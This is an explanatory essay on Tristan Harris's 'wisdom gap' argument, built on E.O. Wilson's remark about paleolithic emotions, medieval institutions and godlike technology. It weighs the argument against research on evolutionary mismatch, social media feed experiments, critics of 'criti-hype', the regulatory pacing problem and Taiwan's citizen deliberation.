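# Tristan Harris's "wisdom gap": Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology

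## E.O. Wilson's 2009 remark and what it claims

In September 2009 the American biologist Edward O. Wilson told an audience at Harvard University that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology." He called this the real problem of humanity. Wilson (1929–2021) was known for his work on ants, for a theory of how species populate islands, and for sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour. He won two Pulitzer Prizes for his books.

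Tristan Harris has quoted Wilson's sentence for years. According to his website, he was a magician as a child, studied in Stanford's Persuasive Technology Lab and became a design ethicist at Google. He then co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns for technology that serves people's interests. Harris uses the sentence to argue that technology gains power faster than people and institutions gain the wisdom to handle it. He and the Center call this shortfall the "wisdom gap". He applied the argument first to social media and, from 2023, to artificial intelligence.

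### The evening at Sanders Theatre

Wilson made the remark in a public conversation with James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, at Harvard's Sanders Theatre on 9 September 2009. The host, the Harvard Museum of Natural History, had billed the evening in *Looking Back, Looking Forward* (2009) as two biologists' reflections on their careers and on the challenges ahead for their science. They spent much of it discussing an old feud. In the 1950s Watson had dismissed Harvard's taxonomists and anatomists, including Wilson, as "stamp collectors".

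Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* gives the fullest account of the exchange. The moderator, the radio journalist Robert Krulwich, eventually asked whether we will solve the crises of the next hundred years. "Yes, if we are honest and smart," Wilson answered. He then described the real problem as the combination of Paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions and godlike technology, which he called "terrifically dangerous" and thought was nearing a point of crisis. His remedy was for people to work out rationally where they come from, who they are and where they are going. He complained that philosophers had abandoned those questions a couple of generations earlier.

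Wilson's original answer was therefore a conditional yes, and the remedy he proposed was intellectual. He did not ask anyone to slow technology down. Three years earlier, in the New York Public Library's *E. O. Wilson in Conversation with Ira Flatow* (2006), he had blamed the state of the planet on science and technology, "Paleolithic obstinacy" and an inadequate global ethic. He then said that science and technology, with a better ethic, could help bring people out of it.

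Nobody seems to have treated the remark as the main news of the evening. The university's own report, Harvard Gazette's *Wilson, Watson reflect on past trials, future directions* (2009), omits it. Whitney's *Scientists Recount Their Shared Pasts*, in the student newspaper, the Harvard Crimson, quotes it in slightly different words. In that version Wilson speaks of "Middle Age institutions" and places the crisis "in the coming decades", while in Harvard Magazine's version the crisis is approaching now. Whitney also gives the context, which was climate change and the loss of biodiversity.

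Wilson published an early version of the line three years before his 2009 remark, in *The Creation* (2006), an extended letter to a Southern Baptist pastor about the destruction of nature (SuperSummary, *The Creation*). The quotation site Quotewise reproduces the passage. He reused the line in *The Social Conquest of Earth* (2012), on a page that Milan (2013) copied out in *Star Wars civilization*, and repeated it on camera for Big Think in 2017 (Wilson, *What Is Human Nature?*). Harris used it in a 2019 talk (Harris, *Humane*), and the Center for Humane Technology put it at the top of a podcast page, *What Is Humane Technology?* (2022).

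| Year | Wording | Where it appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | "Stone Age emotion, medieval self-image, and godlike technology" | Quotewise |
| 2009 | "paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology" | Harvard Magazine |
| 2009 | "Paleolithic emotions, Middle Age institutions, and god-like technologies" | Whitney |
| 2012 | "Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and god-like technology" | Milan |
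| 2017 | "paleolithic emotions and medieval institutions like banks and religions, and god-like technology" | Wilson |
| 2019 | "Paleolithic emotions, Medieval institutions, and Godlike technology" | Harris |
| 2022 | "paleolithic emotions, medieval institutions, and God-like technology" | Center for Humane Technology |

The Center's version opens with "The fundamental problem of humanity", a small change from Harvard Magazine's "real". It also omits Krulwich's question and Wilson's "yes", which matters more because the sentence then reads as a verdict.

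Wilson himself made the more interesting change between 2006 and 2009, when he replaced "self-image" with "institutions" as the middle term. He still proposed rational self-understanding as the remedy. That suits a medieval self-image, which is a set of false beliefs about what human beings are. It is much less obviously a remedy for a slow legislature or a captured regulator. Harris's argument depends on the later wording, since he wants institutions to govern technology.

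### Paleolithic emotions

The first part of Wilson's sentence rests on evolutionary mismatch, the hypothesis that traits that helped our ancestors can cause problems when surroundings change faster than evolution can adapt them. *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch* traces the idea through the geneticist Neel, who worked on changing diets in the 1950s, and the psychologist Bowlby, who coined the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" in the 1960s.

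Sweet food is the standard example. In *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026) describe the response to it as a rule: if food tastes sweet, eat it immediately. For people who were often short of food, and for whom sweetness meant ripe fruit, the rule secured calories before they were gone. Now that companies mass-produce sweet food, the same rule leads to overeating, and with it metabolic and cardiovascular disease. The response still works as it evolved to, but the food supply changed too quickly for selection, which typically needs thousands of generations to build a trait, to revise it.

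Researchers have often used the concept of evolutionary mismatch loosely, as Cofnas (2016) complained in *A teleofunctional account of evolutionary mismatch*. He defines a mismatch as a change in the environment that leaves a trait unable, or less able, to produce the effect for which selection favoured it. Yong and colleagues add that anxiety in the face of a threat, or pain after a loss, is not a mismatch if the system is doing its normal job. Blaming "Paleolithic emotions" in general is therefore too sweeping. The charge holds only for emotions whose inputs can be shown to have changed, as Harris tries to show when he compares checking a phone to playing a slot machine.

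Critics object, first, that humans did not stop evolving in the Stone Age. The evolutionary biologist Marlene Zuk popularised this argument in *Paleofantasy* (2013), which also disputes that our ancestors ever lived in perfect harmony with their surroundings. Ancient DNA has since made the argument much stronger. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the genomes of 15,836 ancient people for gene variants whose frequency moved consistently in one direction, beyond what migration and mixture would predict. They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly acted in the last 10,000 years. One variant that raises the risk of coeliac disease rose in frequency from about 0% to about 20% in 4,000 years. The evidence is not limited to Europe. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global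 patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 people from five world regions and identified 31 significant signals of selection.

This weakens Wilson's remark less than it first appears to, for two reasons. First, the strongest selection that Akbari and colleagues detected involves immunity, blood and inflammation, and they looked for a similar concentration in psychiatric and behavioural traits but did not detect one. They did find shifts in combinations of variants that today predict less schizophrenia and higher cognitive scores, but they caution that nobody knows what those combinations did in ancient societies. Second, the selection was slow. The median selected variant in their study had an advantage of 0.86%. If that is the advantage per generation, then on the simplest model of selection such a variant needs about 94 generations, or more than 2,000 years,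 to go from 10% to 20% of gene copies (the log of the odds ratio, 0.81, divided by 0.0086). Evolution at this rate can respond to farming but is too slow to respond to smartphones.

A second objection is that humans are flexible. *Becoming human in the age of AI* attacks the "myth of the 'stone age brain'", arguing that the capacity to adapt defines human cognition, as the spread of people across every continent shows. *More Thumbs Than Rules* adds that the idea of adaptive lag assumes a fixed environment that shapes people, whereas people change their environment too. Researchers also disagree about which emotions evolved. Wilson thought that tribal loyalty and hostility to outsiders came from competition between groups, but many biologists reject the group selection this requires. *On the use of evolutionary mismatch theories in debating human prosociality* challenges the wider story that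 morality evolved among small warring bands, and rejects the conclusion that large, inclusive societies are an evolutionary anomaly.

Defenders of mismatch can fairly reply to the point about flexibility that a mind made of if–then rules will behave differently in different places. The theory therefore predicts varied behaviour, and claims that the rules themselves change slowly. But this reply makes the theory easy to fit to anything. *Evolutionary Mismatch in Mating*, a paper sympathetic to the approach, derives opposite predictions from the modern freedom to choose a partner. This freedom might lower satisfaction with a relationship because relatives no longer help to choose, or raise it because people compromise less.

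I think most evolutionary researchers could accept a narrower claim than Wilson's phrase: some human responses are old and change over millennia, while a designer who finds one can exploit it within weeks. This is enough for Harris's purposes, but it would not support the stronger idea that human feeling in general is unfit for modern life.

### Medieval institutions

Wilson said little about which institutions he meant. In the 2017 video he gave two examples, banks and religions, and religions fit the rest of his work better. *Where do we come from, who are we*, by Friedemann, collects extracts from *The Social Conquest of Earth*. Within a few lines of the sentence about medieval institutions, Wilson states that religion will never solve the riddle of human existence, and he then writes at length about creation myths, not slow government.

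The word "medieval" is literally apt for universities, parliaments and juries, which have medieval roots, but not for most of the bodies that govern technology. The United States created its first federal regulatory commission, for the railways, in 1887, and its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970; the International Atomic Energy Agency dates from 1957. Governments set these up in response to particular technologies or the damage they did, which is some evidence that institutions can learn. Wilson himself said in 2006 that the Rio conference of 1992 had brought "real strides" in conservation, including research programmes in developing countries.

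If "medieval" is a figure of speech for "too slow", the claim is more plausible but harder to settle, because it has to be checked for each agency and each technology. An old court may adapt quickly, and a new regulator may lack staff or legal powers.

The work of Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker challenges Wilson's remark more directly. Smithsonian Magazine's *Edward O. Wilson’s New Take on Human Nature* sets Wilson's gloom beside Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, which argues that violence has declined although our impulses have stayed much the same. Pinker credits stronger governments, trade, literacy, education and the empowerment of women. If he is right, old emotions do not doom a society whose institutions improve. Wilson's claim would then depend mostly on its middle term, medieval institutions, which he explained least.

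### Godlike technology

Wilson used "godlike" to describe humanity's power over the rest of life. As evidence, he said that humans had dammed most rivers, taken 40% of the solar energy available for photosynthesis, and raised the extinction rate to roughly 100 times its level before humans. In his 2006 conversation with Flatow, he dated the start of the trouble to the Neolithic revolution, ten to twelve thousand years ago, when farmers began converting forest and grassland into fields. Each later advance allowed denser populations and more conversion. His account thus includes technology as old as the plough, while computers play a small and even helpful part, since he cited information technology as proof that people could live better while using less energy and material.

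In his 2019 talk, Harris is instead concerned with "exponential tech" that acts on minds. As a design ethicist at Google, he had thought about the instincts of two billion people, and he argued that technology overwhelms human weaknesses long before it surpasses human strengths. Wilson was concerned with technology that destroys habitats and mainly harms other species and human descendants, while the technology Harris describes captures attention and harms its users and their ability to make decisions together. Both are powerful technologies used with poor foresight, so the borrowing is reasonable. But extinction rates are not evidence of what a news feed does to a teenager, so Harris has to make that case separately.

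### Earlier versions of the thought

Other people had noticed the imbalance well before Wilson. In *Social Change* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn used the term "cultural lag" for the delay between a change in material conditions and the adjustment of customs and laws to fit it. One of his examples was industrial accidents, which multiplied with factory machinery decades before American states passed laws to compensate injured workers. General Omar Bradley, then chief of staff of the US Army, made the point in moral terms in a 1948 Armistice Day address, describing a world of "nuclear giants and ethical infants". In *Pale Blue Dot* (1994), the astronomer Carl Sagan wrote that humanity had become powerful without becoming equally wise, which is closer to Harris's "wisdom gap" than anything in Wilson. Ogburn's version is the easiest to test because one can identify the technology,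 the law and the number of years between them.

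## Harris's case against social media, 2019 to 2022

In April 2019 Harris launched a public campaign built on Wilson's sentence with a presentation in San Francisco called "Humane: A New Agenda for Tech". Wallerstein's *Does Silicon Valley have a conscience again?* (2019) dates the presentation to 23 April. About 300 people attended, according to Axios' *Former Googler outlines how Big Tech can stop "downgrading humanity"* (2019). Many were academics, nonprofit leaders or longtime critics of technology, and a few worked at Apple, Google or Twitter.

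Harris opened with complaints that the press usually covered as separate scandals, including addiction, polarization, election manipulation and teenage mental health. He claimed that they all had the same cause, which he described using Wilson's sentence. He said technology had already overpowered human weaknesses. Drawing on his past as a magician, he reasoned that a performer doesn't have to be cleverer than the audience and only needs to know where its attention fails.

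### Human downgrading

Harris called the combined damage to attention spans, civility, close relationships and shared beliefs "human downgrading". He blamed the attention economy, in which companies compete for people's time, usually to sell advertising. This competition pushes each company to exploit deeper instincts, in what he called a race to the bottom of the brain stem. An app might begin by making its feed work like a slot machine, and later do better by getting users hooked on receiving attention themselves, through likes and follower counts.

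His main example was YouTube's recommendation engine, which he described roughly as follows:

1. You press play, meaning to watch one video.
2. YouTube holds a predictive model of you, which it has assembled from your clicks, likes and viewing history and from the behaviour of similar people. Harris calls this a "voodoo doll".
3. The system tries candidate videos on the model and estimates how long each would keep you watching.
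4. It offers you the likeliest one, then repeats the process. Two hours later you are still there.
5. Extreme videos hold attention better than calm ones, so across a billion hours of daily viewing the selection tilts towards what Harris called "Crazytown", although no engineer wanted that.

The first four steps describe an ordinary recommender system, and few people would dispute them. The fifth is an empirical claim, which Harris supported with striking cases. He said that two years earlier, about 20% of Google's search results about a flat earth had favoured the idea, compared with 35% of YouTube's search results and 90% of its recommendations. These figures cover only one topic and measure what the systems offered, not how it affected viewers. Later evidence is less favourable to his claim. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users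 to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, tracked 1,181 Americans in 2020. They found that viewing of extremist channels was concentrated among people who already held strong racial or gender resentments, and that YouTube seldom recommended such channels to people who did not subscribe to them.

But that study came after YouTube had changed its system, and Harris had said in the 2019 presentation that the company had "cranked down" several of his examples. He worried about the cases nobody had reported, especially in languages the engineers did not speak. He said that during a recent genocide in Burma, Facebook had four Burmese speakers for 7.3 million users there.

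Harris's claims about mental health had weaker support. He showed a graph of depressive symptoms among girls rising after about 2013 and said the research demonstrated the cause "pretty deterministically", but a trend alone cannot establish a cause. In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Orben and Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being among more than 350,000 adolescents. Their figure covers all digital technology, so it could hide a larger effect of social media on some girls, but it is hard to reconcile with his certainty.

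Near the middle of the talk, Harris said that problems such as climate change and inequality are growing, and so is the need for people to agree and think critically, while human downgrading reduces their capacity to do either. This argument has the same structure as the later definition of the wisdom gap, though he did not yet call it that.

### The remedies of 2019

Harris dismissed most of the popular fixes. He compared turning a phone's screen grey to banning straws to stop climate change. He thought ethics courses for engineers were worthwhile but far too small, and that waiting for more research would take too long. He wanted companies to redesign social systems around human needs, to make predictive AI act as a fiduciary (someone legally bound to serve a client's interests, such as a lawyer), and to compete on whether they improve people's lives.

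Some of Harris's proposals were concrete. People who feel low tend to forget which friends would welcome a call, so a phone could remind them. Strangers find common ground more easily in small, well-moderated groups than in mass broadcasts, so platforms could make small groups the default. He also pointed to Change My View, a forum that began on Reddit, where users earn a mark for changing someone's mind.

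In December 2019 Harris turned from design to policy in a New York Times essay, *Our Brains Are No Match for Our Technology*. He made three proposals:

- a "downgrading tax" on the largest companies, which would rise with the time and engagement they extract, make selling attention prohibitively expensive, and pay for public education and good journalism;
- subscription services that support people's lives offline, in place of free platforms that profit from compulsive use;
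- technology that protects people from disinformation, malicious viral content and distortions such as deepfakes.

Belgroun, Michel and Gandon have since worked on the first idea. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* argues for a Pigouvian tax on attention capture, meaning a tax that charges a business for harm it imposes on others. It treats attention as a common good that companies over-exploit, much as fleets overfish. It is hard to choose what to tax. A tax on minutes would charge the same for an hour of lectures as for an hour of outrage-provoking posts, and a tax on harmful minutes would need someone to decide which minutes are harmful.

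### The wisdom gap, defined

Harris made a more hopeful version of the argument at the SXSW festival on 12 March 2022, in a session that SXSW's *Humane Technology* (2022) describes as a search for solutions to the problems raised in *The Social Dilemma*. He was the central figure in that 2020 Netflix documentary, which had made him famous. In April, while introducing an online course, the Center for Humane Technology defined the wisdom gap as the distance between how complex the world is and how well people can understand it and respond. Unfinished's *How Can Wisdom Protect Humanity From Technology?*, a summary of a Harris masterclass, gives climate-driven migration and global economic fragility as examples of that complexity.

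The Center argues that technology widens the gap in two ways. It makes issues more complex, for instance through synthetic media that make the truth harder to find. It also pushes people into narrower and more polarizing narratives, which weakens sense-making, Harris's word for how people and societies work out what is true and what to do about it. The two mechanisms overlap more than the Center acknowledges. A fake video about climate change damages sense-making by making the problem harder to learn about, but it does not make the problem itself harder. Complexity and sense-making also have no common unit, so nobody can measure the gap or show that it has grown. Researchers can at least test whether feeds push people into narrower and more polarizing narratives.

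Wisdom, on this definition, means understanding a problem and responding to it adequately. Harris had already described how to achieve it at the end of his 2019 presentation. Answering Wilson's sentence term by term, he said we should embrace our Paleolithic emotions and upgrade our medieval institutions, and so gain the wisdom to wield godlike technology. Embracing the emotions means admitting human weaknesses and designing around them. Wisdom comes last because it depends on the other two steps. It begins with noticing how one is being steered, since in Harris's view a person who notices has a choice again. This is close to the self-understanding that Wilson recommended, though Harris adds taxes and laws.

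The Center's course tried to teach this to the people who build products. It teaches engineers to respect vulnerabilities such as confirmation bias instead of giving users whatever they want, and to put shared understanding above personal relevance. According to the Center for Humane Technology's *Foundations of Humane Technology*, more than 17,000 people from over 130 countries have taken part, including staff from Meta and Apple. The Center has paused the course while it prepares a second version. The enrolment figures show interest within the industry, but they are not evidence that any product changed.

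### What happens when researchers change the feed

Academics and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, together ran the largest tests of the second mechanism during the 2020 US election. Guess and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, studied 23,391 consenting Facebook users and 21,373 consenting Instagram users. For three months a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithmic ranking.

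The results partly supported Harris. People without the algorithm spent much less time on the platforms, so the ranking does hold attention, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. But contrary to his claim that the algorithm tilts users towards "Crazytown", they also saw more material from untrustworthy sources, over two-thirds more on Facebook. Their hostility to the other party, division on issues and political knowledge did not change significantly.

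Two companion experiments also lasted three months. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan and colleagues cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third in an experiment with 23,377 users. They detected no change in any of eight measures of attitude and ruled out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of hostility to about the 45th. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions* (2023), Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts, which make content go viral. Polarization did not detectably change, and knowledge of the news fell because people saw less news of any kind.

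These results are evidence against the claim that feed ranking was a major cause of polarization among American adults in late 2020, but weaker evidence against a similar claim about the previous decade. Harris told an interviewer that autumn that Facebook was doing some of the heaviest "clamping down" in its history. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in a letter to *Science*, showed that Facebook's emergency measures had reduced untrustworthy news in ordinary feeds during the study, so the comparison group was not using Facebook's usual algorithm.

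An experiment on X, formerly Twitter, did find an effect. Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, recruited 1,256 users during the 2024 presidential campaign. They didn't need X's permission because they used a browser extension that rearranged each feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down for some people and up for others. After ten days, people who saw fewer of these posts felt warmer towards the opposing party by slightly more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers say the shift is comparable to about three years of average change in the United States.

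This is more consistent with the Meta results than it first appears, because Piccardi's team targeted hostile posts directly, whereas a chronological feed reorders all posts and leaves plenty of hostile ones in place. Switching the algorithm off may also come too late to undo its effects. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned about 5,000 users to either an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Turning the algorithm on made users' views on several issues more conservative, but turning it off did not move them back, apparently because users kept following the activist accounts they had found through it. Neither change significantly affected hostility between the parties.

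Feeds can change political feeling by small amounts under some conditions, but that doesn't settle whether they reduce wisdom. A person can dislike the other party less and understand climate policy no better, and the measure closest to sense-making, knowledge of the news, either stayed flat or got worse when Meta's researchers made feeds less engaging. The experiments also changed only some people's feeds while politicians, newspapers and most other users carried on as before, whereas Harris's claim is about everyone's feed changing together. He has said that after Facebook revised its ranking to favour posts that friends would discuss, several European parties found that their policy documents got fewer views and their polarizing posts got more. If parties change what they say in response, the harm reaches people who never open the app, and an experiment on individual users would not measure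 it.

### Does he overstate what technology can do to minds?

In 2018 Harris said that technology companies had unleashed a "civilization-scale mind control machine". *Cory Doctorow on the True Dangers of Surveillance Capitalism*, an episode of the podcast Machines Like Us, plays the clip before Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights activist, disagrees. His main target is the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, but the objection applies to Harris too. Doctorow argues that the companies exaggerate their powers of persuasion to sell advertising, and that their critics believe them. He thinks the companies are good at targeting instead. Hardly anyone is shopping for a refrigerator at a given moment, so an advertiser who finds people who have just bought houses might sell ten times as many without changing anyone's mind.

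Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology at Virginia Tech, calls this kind of criticism "criti-hype", a term he discusses on a Vice podcast. Such criticism accepts the industry's exaggerated claims about its products but presents them as a threat instead of a promise. Doctorow also uses the term on his blog, Pluralistic, where he finds it odd to catch companies lying about every part of their advertising business and then believe them when they boast that it works.

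*The Social Dilemma* was an easy target for such critics because it portrayed the algorithm as three men at a control desk. According to an essay from Santa Clara University, when Harris was pressed on this, he replied that he was a subject of the film, not its director. He gave fuller answers in a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin, who raised much the same doubts as Vinsel and Doctorow. Wiblin and Harris (2020) published the interview with a transcript as *Tristan Harris on the need to change the incentives of social media* (the second author is the producer, Keiran Harris).

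Harris first replied that advertising is beside the point because platforms influence people through what they recommend. He cited Facebook's own research, leaked to the Wall Street Journal, which attributed 64% of extremist group joins to its recommendation tools. This is his best evidence, and it doesn't depend on the idea that platforms can control minds. But it doesn't show how many of those people would have found such groups anyway. Doctorow thinks many would have ended up somewhere similar, because he believes people become open to conspiracy theories after institutions have failed them.

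Wiblin also raised past moral panics over bicycles and Pac-Man. An economist reviewing the film for the Hoover Institution noted that its one sceptic, the economist Kevin Murphy, makes a similar point about newspapers and television. Harris answered Wiblin that some of the old fears were partly right, and that social media differs in reaching three billion people with a feed tailored to each. On specific harms, he asked listeners to "blur your eyes" and look at the direction of the incentives, because the algorithms change every month. That is a fair warning about any single study, but it also makes his theory hard to disprove, because YouTube recommending conspiracy theories would support it, and if YouTube stops, he says that critics like him forced the change.

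### Human frailty or corporate power?

Ben Tarnoff and Moira Weigel made the political objection in a 2018 Guardian essay, *Why Silicon Valley can't fix itself*. They argued that Harris and his allies set technology against a fixed human nature, although people have always changed along with their tools. This, they said, leads Harris and his allies to treat a question of power as one of design. In their view, companies can adopt humane design and keep control, and may even profit, since attentive users are worth more to advertisers. They wanted democratic control over the platforms instead. Harris's 2019 presentation gave their argument some support, because he counted Mark Zuckerberg's adoption of his slogan "time well spent" as a success and said that only about a thousand people needed to change what they were doing.

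Doctorow argues that the power in question is monopoly. In the Columbia Journalism Review's summary of his view, companies coerce people by restricting their choices, through app stores, dominance of search and social networks that people can't leave without losing their friends. He would break the companies up and give outsiders a legal right to build services that connect to theirs, so that users could leave and still reach their friends. He warns against ordering platforms to police speech, because governments would then depend on the companies staying big enough to do it. Larkin (2026) reports in *Digital life doesn't have to be this way* that Doctorow, speaking at Harvard in the autumn of 2026, was still arguing that monopoly is the problem.

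Harris can reply that he never blamed human weakness alone. In the interview with Wiblin, he said he mainly wanted to change the business model. He suggested Congress could ban finely targeted behavioural advertising on large platforms and require them to charge subscriptions, with a subsidized basic version for people who cannot pay. He also compared Facebook to a voting machine, which no private company may install without rules. He was asking for limits on corporate power, although his proposals would leave one company in charge of three billion people's feeds.

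Harris and Doctorow disagree about competition. In Harris's account, rivalry for attention drives companies to exploit more basic instincts, so breaking up Facebook might produce several companies competing harder to do the same. He can point to Instagram, which responded to serious competition from TikTok with its own endless feed of recommended videos. Doctorow would answer that those companies competed for people who had no easy way to take their friends elsewhere, and that he would ban the worst uses of personal data outright.

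## Applying the gap to AI governance, from 2023

In January 2023, people inside the AI labs called Harris and Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology, according to The Great Simplification's *TGS 214 Tristan Harris Transcript* (2026). Harris said on the podcast Modern Wisdom that the callers told him the race between companies was out of control and a large jump in capability, GPT-4, was coming (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2026). They asked him to use his contacts in Washington to "wake up the institutions".

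On 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4, Harris and Raskin gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak introduced it, according to a transcript on The Singju Post. Harris and Raskin argued that existing AI already threatened a functioning society and that companies were racing to deploy it without adequate safeguards. They also asked how institutions would have to change, a question Harris soon tied to the wisdom gap.

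### Two lines

Harris applied the gap to AI governance most clearly in a May 2023 interview with Issues in Science and Technology, *The Complexity of Technology’s Consequences Is Going Up Exponentially*. He said the complexity of technology's consequences is rising exponentially, while "wisdom and awareness" in institutions and culture are not. Risk, fragility and externalities (costs that fall on people outside a transaction) grow in the gap between the two. He said existential risk grows there too if AI has capabilities that governing institutions can't anticipate and head off.

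This is narrower than the Center's 2022 definition, which compared the complexity of the whole world with people's ability to understand it. It is also easier to apply, because one can at least ask whether a particular regulator foresaw a particular harm.

Harris gave two examples of the gap. The first was that GPT-4 could correct some of its own errors when a user asked it to reflect on them, an ability researchers studied only after the model was public. The second was a 65-billion-parameter model from Facebook that had leaked online and that he said he could run on his MacBook. The first example fits the gap well. The second mostly illustrates a different problem, because even a quick legislature cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

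The interview doesn't quote Wilson, but Harris applied Wilson's sentence directly to AI on Modern Wisdom in April 2026. He said that Paleolithic brains go into denial when new information overwhelms them, that the medieval institutions date "from the 18th century", and that AI makes 24th-century technology crash down on 21st-century society (a joke he credited to the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra). Later in the episode he restated Wilson's mismatch as a difference in clock rates, with brains and institutions updating slowly and technology updating quickly.

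If the trouble is a difference in speed, Harris named two ways to reduce it in 2023. Developers could slow down, as the "Pause Giant AI Experiments" letter had asked that March, or governance could speed up until its "evolutionary update loop" is as fast as technology's. He thought existing institutions could not move that fast.

### The pacing problem, with numbers

Legal scholars call it the pacing problem when technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, co-edited a book on the problem in 2011, when the technologies causing concern included nanotechnology and synthetic biology.

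An illustrative calculation with hypothetical inputs makes Harris's two remedies easier to compare. If capability doubles every *d* months and lawmakers revise the rules every *T* months, capability grows by a factor of 2^(T/d) between revisions.

| Months between revisions (T) | Months for capability to double (d) | Growth between revisions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 6 | 16-fold |
| 12 | 6 | 4-fold |
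| 24 | 12 | 4-fold |
| 12 | 12 | 2-fold |

Only the ratio of T to d matters, so halving T, the time between revisions, has the same effect as doubling d, the time it takes capability to double. Because the ratio is an exponent, moderate changes to either have large effects.

The calculation leaves out a lot, above all wisdom, which has no unit. It compares capability with how often rules are revised, but a parliament could revise its rules every year and understand AI no better each time. Capability has no agreed unit either, so "twice as capable" depends on the test. Harris's rising line is also about consequences, which may arrive long after a capability does or not at all. And some rules hardly need updating, such as a duty to take reasonable care, which applies to a new product without being amended.

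Revising rules sooner also has a drawback, which the formula leaves out. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't tell what a technology will do until it is too late to manage it easily. Lawmakers who act early therefore have less information. Amodei says Anthropic has seen this with its own voluntary safety policy. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements for future models, 95% of the compliance effort is likely to go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are missing from the list.

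### Assemblies and "self-improving governance"

In 2023, Harris thought governing AI would take more than an act of Congress. Nuclear weapons had required treaties and new international bodies, and he said AI would be similar. But he wanted to start with citizens, because he thought social media had left institutions without the legitimacy to act. His example was the Disinformation Governance Board, which the Biden administration set up in 2022. Critics called it a "Ministry of Truth", the phrase went viral, and the administration soon disbanded the board.

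Harris proposed that a representative group of 100 citizens spend three days with experts and settle one narrow question, such as how to pay artists whose work trains AI. He said nobody could dispute the legitimacy of the group's proposal, because no lobby or company had written it. This is too optimistic, because an assembly can't make anyone enact its proposal, even if people respect it. In France's climate convention of 2019–20, 150 randomly chosen citizens made 149 proposals. President Macron had promised to pass them on "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them.

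Harris's model was Taiwan, particularly Audrey Tang, then its digital minister. In the *Interview with Your Undivided Attention podcast*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, he calls Tang the best living example of how to upgrade an 18th-century democracy to withstand AI. The Taiwanese process grew out of a protest in 2014. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) recounts how opponents of a trade deal with China occupied the legislature for three weeks, and how g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, helped to defuse the crisis. The consultation platform vTaiwan later used some of the same tools.

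One of them, Pol.is, lets people submit short statements and vote on each other's, but not reply. The software groups people who vote alike and highlights "bridging statements", which win support across the groups. Participants gain prominence by writing something their opponents can accept, which is nearly the opposite of what Harris says engagement-driven feeds reward.

The best-known case is the dispute over Uber in 2015. Tang says in an interview on archive.tw (2026) that ideas from the process went into law and settled the dispute within a few months. By early 2018 vTaiwan's organisers had counted 26 issues, more than 80% of which they said had led to government action. That is a small number of issues, and the government was never obliged to follow the results.

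A later case is closer to Harris's proposal. In March 2024 Tang's ministry texted 200,000 randomly chosen people to ask about online scams, many of which used deepfakes of celebrities. About 450 of those who volunteered then deliberated online in groups of about ten. The legislature passed an anti-fraud law in July, so T in the calculation above was four months for this one problem. Tang has since said that scam advertisements impersonating well-known people fell by more than 90%. But almost everyone dislikes scams, so a question that sets workers against employers, or Taiwan's chip industry against its allies, would be a harder test.

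Supporters often cite a larger figure. Graham, in *Audrey Tang Wants You to Sleep More*, credits Tang with helping to push trust in the government from single digits to 70%. But Taiwan also changed its governing party in 2016 and kept Covid deaths very low in 2020, so we can't attribute much of that rise to the assemblies without better evidence. The evidence for the bridging method itself is firmer. Weyl and his co-authors point to X's Community Notes, which uses the same logic to choose which corrections to display, and report that a note roughly halves resharing of the post it is attached to.

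In Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin*, Tang also proposed measuring governance by timing how long a company takes to mitigate a harm after someone reports it, and publishing the results as a scoreboard. During the pandemic, people in Taiwan could phone in what they had noticed, and officials responded at a daily briefing within 24 hours. The scoreboard would measure responsiveness, which is only part of wisdom, but anyone could check it. Raskin pointed out that it would work for acute harms with an obvious cause, but would push companies towards harms that are slow, diffuse and hard to attribute. Tang answered that existing agencies should deal with the harms closest to them, and that collective effort should go to damage that no agency covers, such as a loss of trust. Harris then wondered about something like an environmental protection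 agency for public knowledge. Tang replied by describing Taiwan's work on its own foundation model, and suggested that governments could expose hidden harms through the channels they already use to share information about cybersecurity threats.

In April 2026, Harris said on Modern Wisdom that we should build "self-improving governance" instead of recursively self-improving AI. He suggested using AI to find laws that no longer serve a purpose and help rewrite them for current technology. He also described a "national dialogue on AI", due within months, in which people would propose rules, vote on them and see where they agree. He imagined a web page showing that 600,000 people had voted and 96% wanted international limits.

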